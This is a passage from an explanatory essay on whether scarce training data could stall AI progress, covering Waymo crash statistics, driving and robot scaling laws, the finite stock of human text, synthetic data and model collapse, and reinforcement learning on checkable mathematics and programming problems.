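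These figures come from Waymo itself, and some of its choices are open to question. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities it covers gets much snow. Critics cited by Infobae also say that the average human-driven car is older and lacks automatic emergency braking, so part of the benefit comes from better equipment. A study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo partly answers this criticism, because it found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles for Waymo than for recent models driven by people.

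IIHS independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. For injury crashes alone, the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

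It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles given by the rule of three, but that figure assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo's record includes some. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical test of fatalities.

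The supply of driving data has grown quickly. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, as many as IIHS could study for the four years to 2024. At this rate, Waymo would take about 12 years to multiply its total mileage by ten, the increase needed for one more nine of reliability. If it doubled its annual mileage every year, it would take less than four years.

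Passengers also pay for part of this driving, so some of the data is a by-product of ordinary business, like the records clerks entered into databases as part of their work. But California's data for the third quarter of 2026 show that nearly half of Waymo's miles there carried no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

### How much of the driving is learned

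Waymo relies on more than learning from data, so its success doesn't show that a purely data-driven method can reach eight or more nines of reliability. Besides cameras, its cars carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Human drivers map the streets before the service opens in a new city. In confusing situations, a car can request information from a remote worker. Waymo also tests each new version in simulation and releases it only after a formal review of the evidence that it is safe.

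*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo research model that learned from human drivers how traffic moves. Other software gives the model a map of the lanes, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of each nearby road user. The model then predicts how up to eight of these road users will move over the next 11 seconds. It has far less to learn than if it started from raw pixels, because the map and the tracking software have already reduced millions of pixels to a short description.

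Nobody can tell from the crash rates how much each component contributes, because all of them were in use on every driverless mile. But the combination matches what Russell recommended, and it conflicts with the second premise of the argument for an AI winter, that examples are the system's only source of competence.

Unexpected situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026, 17 years after the project began, to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

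Tesla has relied much more on data. Its cars use cameras but no lidar, and since 2024 a neural network trained on video from customers' cars has produced most of the driving behaviour directly from the images. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles while supervising the system, many times Waymo's driverless total. Yet Tesla opened its first robotaxi service only in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in each car. It began offering some rides without an employee in January 2026. That month Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because of the long tail of unusual situations.

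Tesla's slower progress suggests that extra sensors and maps can replace a lot of data, but Tesla and Waymo also had different aims. Tesla wanted a cheap system that works on almost any road, while Waymo started in particular areas and expanded from there. Supervised miles are weaker evidence of safety, because the human driver prevents some of the crashes. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

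### Scaling laws for driving

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how driving models improve with more data and computation, using 447,000 hours of recordings from Waymo cars with human drivers. They trained 84 models, the largest about 130 times the size of the smallest, and found that prediction error fell as a power law in computation. Making the best use of ten times the computation required about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples.

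The models then drove in a simulator. Every tenth of a second, a program drew 128 possible paths from the model and chose one that was close to the others and made good progress. A 30-second run counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell roughly as a power law, so better prediction led to better driving.

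Extending this curve to eight nines would be risky because the experiments covered only a little more than a hundredfold range of computation, and the formula fitted the prediction errors better when it included a minimum error that more computation could not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether this minimum reflected real unpredictability in traffic or limits of their data. They also counted a car as failing when it was merely more cautious than a person, so the curve does not forecast crashes.

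The dataset contained only 5.6 million miles of driving, about as much as Waymo's fleet now covers in ten days. Waymo therefore has plenty of raw mileage, though useful mileage may be scarce. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, and so were trained on many more examples relative to their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because unusual manoeuvres are so rare in the data.

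Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied a system closer to Tesla's, which goes directly from camera images to a path. They trained it on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, doubling the amount each time. About 92% of the data showed a car keeping to its lane, 5% turning and 3% changing lanes. The smallest set therefore had about half an hour of lane changes and the largest about 250 hours, and most of the data added with each doubling showed more lane keeping. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarizes the result as a roughly log-linear trend, both in predictions and in simulated driving.

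According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. A large fleet makes such scenarios practical to collect, because a program can discard thousands of ordinary miles and keep the one with a fallen ladder. But the fleet can't record an event that none of its cars has encountered, and a simulator produces only the kinds of event its designers or its training data allow.

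### Why robots have no equivalent of web text

Cars have a great advantage over other robots because millions of people already operate the same machine with the same controls, so a carmaker can record what drivers see and do at no extra labour cost.

A robot that folds laundry needs similar pairs of observations and actions. Videos of people folding laundry are common, but they don't record how hard the fingers pressed or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Robots also differ in their arms, hands and cameras, so recordings from one may not suit another. Language models don't have this problem because they produce words, and the web already consists of words. Most robot data comes from people who operate a robot by remote control or carry a handheld gripper with a camera, and somebody has to pay them for every hour.

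Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, called this shortage a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, which is about 12.6 trillion words at 240 words a minute without a break. Robot data, also measured in hours, amounts to far less time.

The comparison is rough. An hour of robot video contains far more data than an hour of reading, though much of it is redundant, and nobody knows whether a useful robot needs as many hours of experience as a chatbot needs of text. Baniodeh and colleagues trained their driving models on the equivalent of 51 years of driving. Goldberg's figure is therefore better evidence that robots can't be trained the way language models are than that they need 100,000 years of data.

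Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell for particular jobs, then collecting data as they work. His examples were Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a company he helped found that makes parcel-sorting robots.

### What robot experiments have measured

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested which kind of data helps a robot most. People with handheld grippers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations of everyday tasks, such as pouring water and putting a computer mouse in its place. The researchers varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations per room-object combination. They then tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times in new rooms and with new objects.

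The robots' performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of different rooms and objects. More demonstrations with the same object in the same room soon stopped helping. This fits the evidence from image datasets, where more pictures of common things do little to improve performance on rare ones. In a final test, four people collected data in many places during one afternoon, and robots trained on that data succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new surroundings.

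Four people working for an afternoon collect a tiny amount of data, but each robot learned a single short task, with a success rate of only 90%. At that rate, a household robot that performed 100 such actions a day would fail about ten times. If it had to complete ten actions in a row, it would finish about 35% of the time. Lin and colleagues measured how skills carry over to new places, not how much data it takes to raise the success rate from 90% to 99.99%.

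Larger datasets combine many tasks. AgiBot World, a Chinese dataset published in 2025, contains more than a million recorded movements from about 100 robots, or roughly 3,000 hours. In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI said it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also reported that performance improved with more data, following a power law. Outsiders can't check the company's data.

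If they are correct, GEN-0 had about 31 years of experience, or about 1/3,200 of Goldberg's 100,000 years. At 10,000 hours a week, reaching 100,000 years would take almost 1,700 years. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 12 years.

Developers are also trying to manage with less robot data. Physical Intelligence, another American company, trained its π0.5 model in 2025 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, together with data from other robots and from the web. It reported that the robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, and that after training in about 100 homes they did almost as well as robots trained in the test homes. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) instead used some 20,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore while working with their hands, and found that prediction error improved log-linearly as the hours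 increased. If such video can replace most robot recordings, training data will be much easier to supply, because people already do this work every day and need only wear a camera.

### Whether the contraction was a small winter

The retreat from self-driving cars between 2020 and 2024 looks more like a shakeout, in which most competitors fail and money moves to the leader, than an AI winter. As in an AI winter, large companies closed or sold their projects, and the technology's reputation suffered. But Waymo expanded throughout the period and raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, two months before GM abandoned Cruise's robotaxis.

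The need for data contributed to company failures mainly by causing delay. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year and its fleet's mileage grows tenfold every three years. If each added nine of reliability requires ten times as much driving, it takes three more years and $3 billion before the company can sell its first driverless ride. Investors who expected a product in 2020 may not be willing to pay for two more nines. The company can then fail even though the remaining problem is solvable and its data is growing exponentially.

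Other causes mattered at least as much. Interest rates rose in 2022, which made distant profits less attractive, and Ford decided that driver assistance would pay sooner. Cruise lost its permits because of one accident and its dealings with the regulator. A shortage of data also can't explain why Waymo succeeded in the same cities, with the same wide range of rare events. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could pay for the delay, and Waymo's engineers had reduced the need for data with maps, sensors and planning.

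The winter that Chawla and colleagues feared did not spread to the rest of AI, where investment grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The closures also did not discourage investors from funding robots that have far less data than self-driving cars had. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced more than $1 billion of new funding in September 2025. Its investors face the same risk as Argo's did, that the robots will improve steadily but need several more years of expensive practice than the company can afford.

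## Language models and the supply of human text

Language models have far more data to learn from than robots do, but the stock of human writing is finite and grows slowly. Researchers have measured how a model's errors fall as it trains on more text and estimated how much text exists, so for language models we can compare the data they need with the data available in the same unit.

### Predicting the next token

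Language models process text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. An English token averages about 0.8 words. During pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model to give that token a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the passage itself supplies the correct next token.

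Researchers call the error in these predictions the loss. For a single token it is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50%, 2.3 if p is 10% and 4.6 if p is 1%. Researchers report the average over many tokens. A model with an average loss of 2 predicts about as well as if it had to guess among seven equally likely tokens each time.

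### How much text it takes to lower the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For models large enough that only the amount of text held them back, they found

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. Doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.095), or about 1,500 times as much text. Their largest dataset was only about 1,000 times the size of the smallest, so the whole experiment covered slightly less than one halving.

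According to this formula, enough text would bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked. Kaplan and colleagues knew that it had to level off somewhere, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will choose. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this limit. They trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and fitted

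loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the estimated minimum loss, set by how unpredictable the text itself is. Only the last term depends on the amount of text, and halving that term takes about 12 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked this formula by recovering 240 data points from the colours in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts. The published numbers fitted the points badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded an exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorts the last term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, as they later confirmed. The corrected fit has a higher floor and needs less additional text to halve the last term.

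| Fit | Exponent for data | Floor | What halves | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | None | The whole loss | About 1,500 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.69 | The part that depends on data | About 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 1.82 | The part that depends on data | About 6.7 times |

Most of the gap between 1,500 and 12 comes from the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. For a very large model, that formula gives a loss of about 2.8 at 1 billion tokens and 2.3 at 10 billion, a fall of 19%. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a fall of 20%, so the two nearly agree within the range of their experiments. They diverge with larger datasets, where going from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 20% under Kaplan and colleagues' formula but by only about 7% under Hoffmann and colleagues'. Because the floor is 1.69,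 no amount of text can halve a loss of 2.8 under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

The experiments also differed in their methods. A training program normally makes large adjustments to the model at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, however much text it covered, which made training on less text look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should use a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2, which made text a much more important input.

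Nobody has fully explained why the loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes that the exponent comes from the text. Tokens far apart are only weakly related, so a model needs more data to detect the relationship. If the strength of the relationship halves when the distance doubles, learning to use context twice as far back takes four times the data. Each extension of the usable context also improves the model's predictions by less than the one before. The paper calculates the exponent from these two rates, without fitting it to any training run, and the result matched small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles. If the explanation is right, a different network design may not change the exponent much.

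### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher. Yet its loss, as estimated from the fitted formulas, was only 1.3% to 2.4% lower than Gopher's.

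A language model can learn a skill such as calculation while its loss barely changes, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are either easy to predict or impossible to predict well. Suppose that one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.022, about 1% of a loss of 2.

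Errors also accumulate over a long answer, as they do over a robot's chain of actions. Raising per-token accuracy from 97% to 99% increases the share of correct 100-token solutions from 5% to 37%.

Neither formula includes a measure of task difficulty, and the trends in image recognition don't either. The formulas show that each further improvement in prediction requires a lot more resources, but they don't show that data needs grow exponentially with difficulty.

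### How much text exists

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, have made the best-known estimate. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Two years later they revised the paper and moved the date to 2028. The method behind the Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) version has three steps:

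1. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each and about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
2. After removing duplicates, developers can use only 10% to 40% of web text without harming the model.
3. A model can train on the same text more than once, which makes the stock worth up to five times its size.

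If a fifth of the text is usable and training on it repeatedly triples its value, 510 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 300 trillion. This is the central estimate, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 2022 estimate was much lower because it rested on the assumption that good training data had to include a large share of books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections.

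Training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, far faster than text on the web, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated was growing by 0% to 10% a year. The largest datasets whose size was public had about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the stock of 300 trillion, and at that growth rate they would match the stock in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

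At this rate of growth, a stock ten times as large would last just 2.6 years longer, so even a large error in the estimate changes the date only slightly. The developers' choice of model size matters almost as much. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which appeals to companies with millions of users. The stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, and would have run out in 2025 if they used 100 times as many.

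In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that computing power was growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He said that pre-training in its present form would therefore end, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He compared data to a fossil fuel, although training a model on text does not use it up, as burning oil does.

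### The forecast in late 2026

Outsiders can't directly check how much of the stock of human text developers have used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most computation-intensive models. Epoch AI lists the dataset sizes that developers have published or that it could estimate.

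| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 trillion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |

Training datasets grew about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3, close to the forecast rate. If that rate continued, the largest datasets reached about 130 trillion tokens by October 2026. Epoch AI reports faster growth, 3.7-fold a year, for all language datasets since 2010. At that rate, the largest would have reached about 260 trillion tokens, most of the stock. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, but only 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it, so the larger number is doubtful.

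Computation gives another check, since outsiders can estimate it from the hardware. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the number of tokens is

D = √(20C/6)

where C is the number of operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which corresponds to 41 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out at 5 × 10^28, a hundred times as much. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so it would take almost three years to grow a hundredfold, which again points to 2028. But in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs slowed to that rate, they would reach the limit around 2030.

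The forecast is therefore still plausible, though some experts think the limit has already been reached. Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, said in September 2026 that scaling laws still hold, but people talk about them less because companies have run out of public web text to collect (凤凰网, *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？因为数据快爬完了*, 2026). She also promotes merging many specialized models as an alternative, so she has a stake in this explanation being accepted.

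Some sources of new text are shrinking. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) reports that the number fell below 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT's release because programmers now ask AI systems instead. Each question added a problem and several people's answers to the public web, and some of the problems involved software too new for older text to cover.

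The shortage is worse in languages other than English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share applies to the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, fewer than 7 trillion are Chinese before filtering, less than half the number Llama 3 trained on. A model can apply much of what it learns in English to Chinese, but English text contains little about local law or everyday life in China.

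### Repeating text and spending more computation

The easiest substitute for new text is to train on existing text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found, according to a summary by Villalobos and colleagues, that repeating text or adding program code could make up for losing up to 75% of the text. A developer with a quarter of the desired text can thus train on it four times with little harm. Further passes help less and less. Under the fitted law, repetition is at most equivalent to having 3 to 15 times as much text, and reaching the upper end would take an impractical number of passes. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so a developer can't count it again.

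Developers can also use larger models, which Kaplan and colleagues found reached the same loss with fewer tokens. But the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula stays fixed if the amount of text does, so improvement must eventually stop. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off. If computation grows fivefold a year, that is almost three more years of progress.

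Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much better a model can get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They combined four techniques: repeating the text, enlarging the model, penalizing large connection strengths so that the model memorizes less, and training several models independently and averaging their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, this recipe would do as well on 200 million tokens as their baseline method would on 5.17 times as much text. Running several large models for every user would be expensive, so they trained a single model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group. It kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

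Those 200 million tokens are about 1/180,000 of Qwen3's training data. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted laws that the saving persists with larger datasets, but nobody has published a test near Qwen3's scale. If it does persist, a fivefold saving would cover slightly less than two years of dataset growth. They also reported a 17.5-fold saving when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Specialized text is scarce, so saving it may be more valuable than saving ordinary web pages.

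Better training methods are reducing the computation needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to an estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Some of this reduction comes from using data better, though they could not say how much. If most of it does, better methods alone could keep up with the growth in datasets.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Synthetic data comes from a model or simulator rather than from people or the world, and it is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's entire training set. It is uncertain whether a new model can learn anything from synthetic text that it couldn't learn from the human text used to train the model that generated it.

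Training on a model's output can make the next model worse, an effect researchers call model collapse. Suppose a rare term makes up one in every thousand words of human writing. If a model learns this rate correctly and writes 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the term never appears. In that case, a second model trained only on those 1,000 words will never use the term, and neither will any later model trained on the second model's output. If the term instead appears three times, the second model will overuse it. Larger samples slow this process, but even rarer words and facts can still be lost.

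Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *Nature* in 2024 by training each generation of a language model on the previous generation's output. Within a few generations, the models had lost the original range of the data and were producing nonsense, according to the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*. The experiment poorly reflects what developers do, because they keep the human text they already have. If that text stays in the training set, each new generation is still trained on human text in which rare terms appear at roughly their original rate. Stanford HAI reports that later studies avoided collapse in this way, although adding synthetic data to the real data did not necessarily improve the models.

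More than half of newly published online articles were AI-generated by early 2025, according to an estimate by the company Graphite that Stanford HAI reproduces. This makes new human writing harder to find on the web, though it does not reduce the stock of older text.

A more careful method is to have a model rewrite good human text, for example by turning a rambling web page into a textbook passage or a list of questions and answers. The rewrite adds no new facts, but a model may learn the existing ones from it more easily. Stanford HAI found that mixtures of real and synthetic data sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the resulting models were no better than those trained on real data alone. Training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks such as classification. Stanford HAI concluded that there was still no definitive evidence that synthetic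 data could make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training.

This finding covers only published research. Companies that keep their dataset sizes secret presumably also hide their best methods, so they may have found something that works better. Stanford HAI also limited its conclusion to pre-training. Many studies have found that synthetic data helps in later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason.

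Stanford HAI was more optimistic about carefully selecting training text. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model whose developers focused on removing duplicates and picking good text. The model has about 1/90 as many parameters as Grok 4, and Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. For one of these, a mathematics competition, its chart shows 78% for Olmo 3 and 93% for Grok 4. Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from selection. In one experiment they cite, selection helped about as much as having 20% more text.

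### Images, private messages and bought books

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web holds about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion tokens of video, counting each image and each second of video as 30 tokens. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of text would make the raw stock about four times as large, but it would last less than two years longer if training datasets kept growing at the old rate. The figure of 30 tokens is a rough guess. A second of video contains far more detail than that, but it is unclear how much of the detail helps a model to write or reason.

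Social networks and messaging services each hold about a thousand trillion tokens of private text, which could bring the total to 3,000 trillion and delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But using this text would violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits. It is also split between competing companies and is probably of lower quality.

Developers have started to pay for some text. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its articles. In 2026 AI companies were buying used books in batches of 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. If each book has 100,000 words, a million different books contain 125 billion tokens, about 0.3% of Qwen3's training data. Since the books add so little text, companies buying on this scale must be paying for quality or for subjects that the web covers badly.

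Paying people to write new text would cost far more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That many words would come to about 88 trillion tokens, less than a third of the stock of text projected to run out.

Owners of existing text are restricting access to it. Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance, calls this a "data winter" on the website Data Stewards (2026). He means that less data is open to people outside a few rich organizations, even as investment in AI booms. Large companies can buy licences, so the restrictions mainly affect universities and small developers.

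### How much language a child needs

Children learn to talk from far less language than any large model is trained on. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, which is almost 300,000 times as many.

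The comparison is unfair to the model in some respects. The model learns things that no child does, such as the case law of several countries and a dozen programming languages. Children also see and touch the things that people talk about, and adults respond to what they say. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this contact with the physical world is what matters, and that models trained mainly on text will remain limited without it.

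The BabyLM contest limits entrants to 100 million words of text and tests mostly grammar and basic comprehension, to separate language from general knowledge. In the first contest, in 2023, the winning models did better on these tests than a model trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with easy sentences, but this had little success, and changes to the network's design helped more. In the 2024 contest, entries that used more computation generally scored higher under the same limit on text, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result that computation can replace some of the data.

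A language model can learn grammar from about as many words as a child does. From the trillions of other words in its training data, it mostly learns facts, styles and rare skills, and there is much less evidence that these can be learned from small datasets. A small dataset may leave out the only document that contains a particular fact.

### What a shortage of text would slow down

The fitted formulas give a rough estimate of how much the remaining text could improve models. Going from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion would lower the loss by 0.012 under Besiroglu and colleagues' fit and by 0.026 under Hoffmann and colleagues' original, about 1% in both cases. Chinchilla's seven-point lead over Gopher came with a similarly small difference in loss, so the gain might still be worth having. But this calculation extends the formulas to 600 times as much text as the largest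 training runs used to fit them.

After that, adding more web text would bring almost no general improvement. The supply premise in the argument for an AI winter is well supported here, because the stock of human text grows by a few percent a year and no known source could make it grow 2.4-fold. Progress would likely slow on obscure facts and on languages with little writing, and companies that can afford licences would likely have a growing advantage.

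Developers who run short of text can still build larger models, repeat their data or do more training after pre-training. At past rates of growth, most of these substitutes delay the effects of a shortage by two or three years each, but some overlap, so their gains do not simply add up. In mathematics and programming, models can also train on their own attempts, because programs can check them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability in September 2026. No program can check whether legal advice is wise or a short story is good, so models still depend much more on human writing for such work.

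## Mathematics, programming and puzzles whose answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a model can write as many attempts at a problem as its owner can pay for, and a program can mark each one right or wrong. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses these marked attempts to train the model to repeat whatever led to a right answer more often. People still supply the problems and the checking program, but they no longer need to write the solutions.

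### AlphaZero's games against itself

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing games whose rules determine the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

AlphaZero's network receives a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program tries out continuations, concentrating on the moves the network rates highly. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The training program then moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search explored most, and its estimates towards the actual result. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games to learn from.

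*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero took about 20 million training games to reach a superhuman level at chess and 44 million, or nine hours, to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. Those 44 million games are about 240 times the 182,500 that a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years. The number hardly mattered because DeepMind's computers produced more than 1,300 games a second. A chess program also simulates chess exactly, whereas a driving simulator only approximates traffic.

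### How DeepSeek-R1 learned from its own attempts

A language model that began with random tokens would almost never produce a correct solution to a mathematics problem, so developers start from a pre-trained model. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first version, R1-Zero, then learned as follows:

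1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the code on a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required format.
3. The training program compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

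4. It then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

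Each step of R1-Zero's training covered 512 attempts at 32 questions, so 10,400 steps come to about 5.3 million attempts. On problems from the AIME, an American secondary-school competition, the share of correct attempts rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that R1-Zero achieved this without any human-written reasoning to imitate at this stage.

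R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained the final R1 on several thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It kept the best of the resulting model's answers, combined them with material on other subjects, and trained on the resulting set of about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning also covered general requests. No program could mark the answers to these, so a neural network trained on preferences scored them.

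The model's attempts are synthetic data, but a checker marks the answers and wrong ones receive no reward, which reduces the risk of model collapse. R1 still depended on human text for pre-training and on people to provide problems with known answers.

### Scores since 2025

Leading models have since improved very quickly on tests with checkable answers. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, François Chollet, who created the series, and his colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

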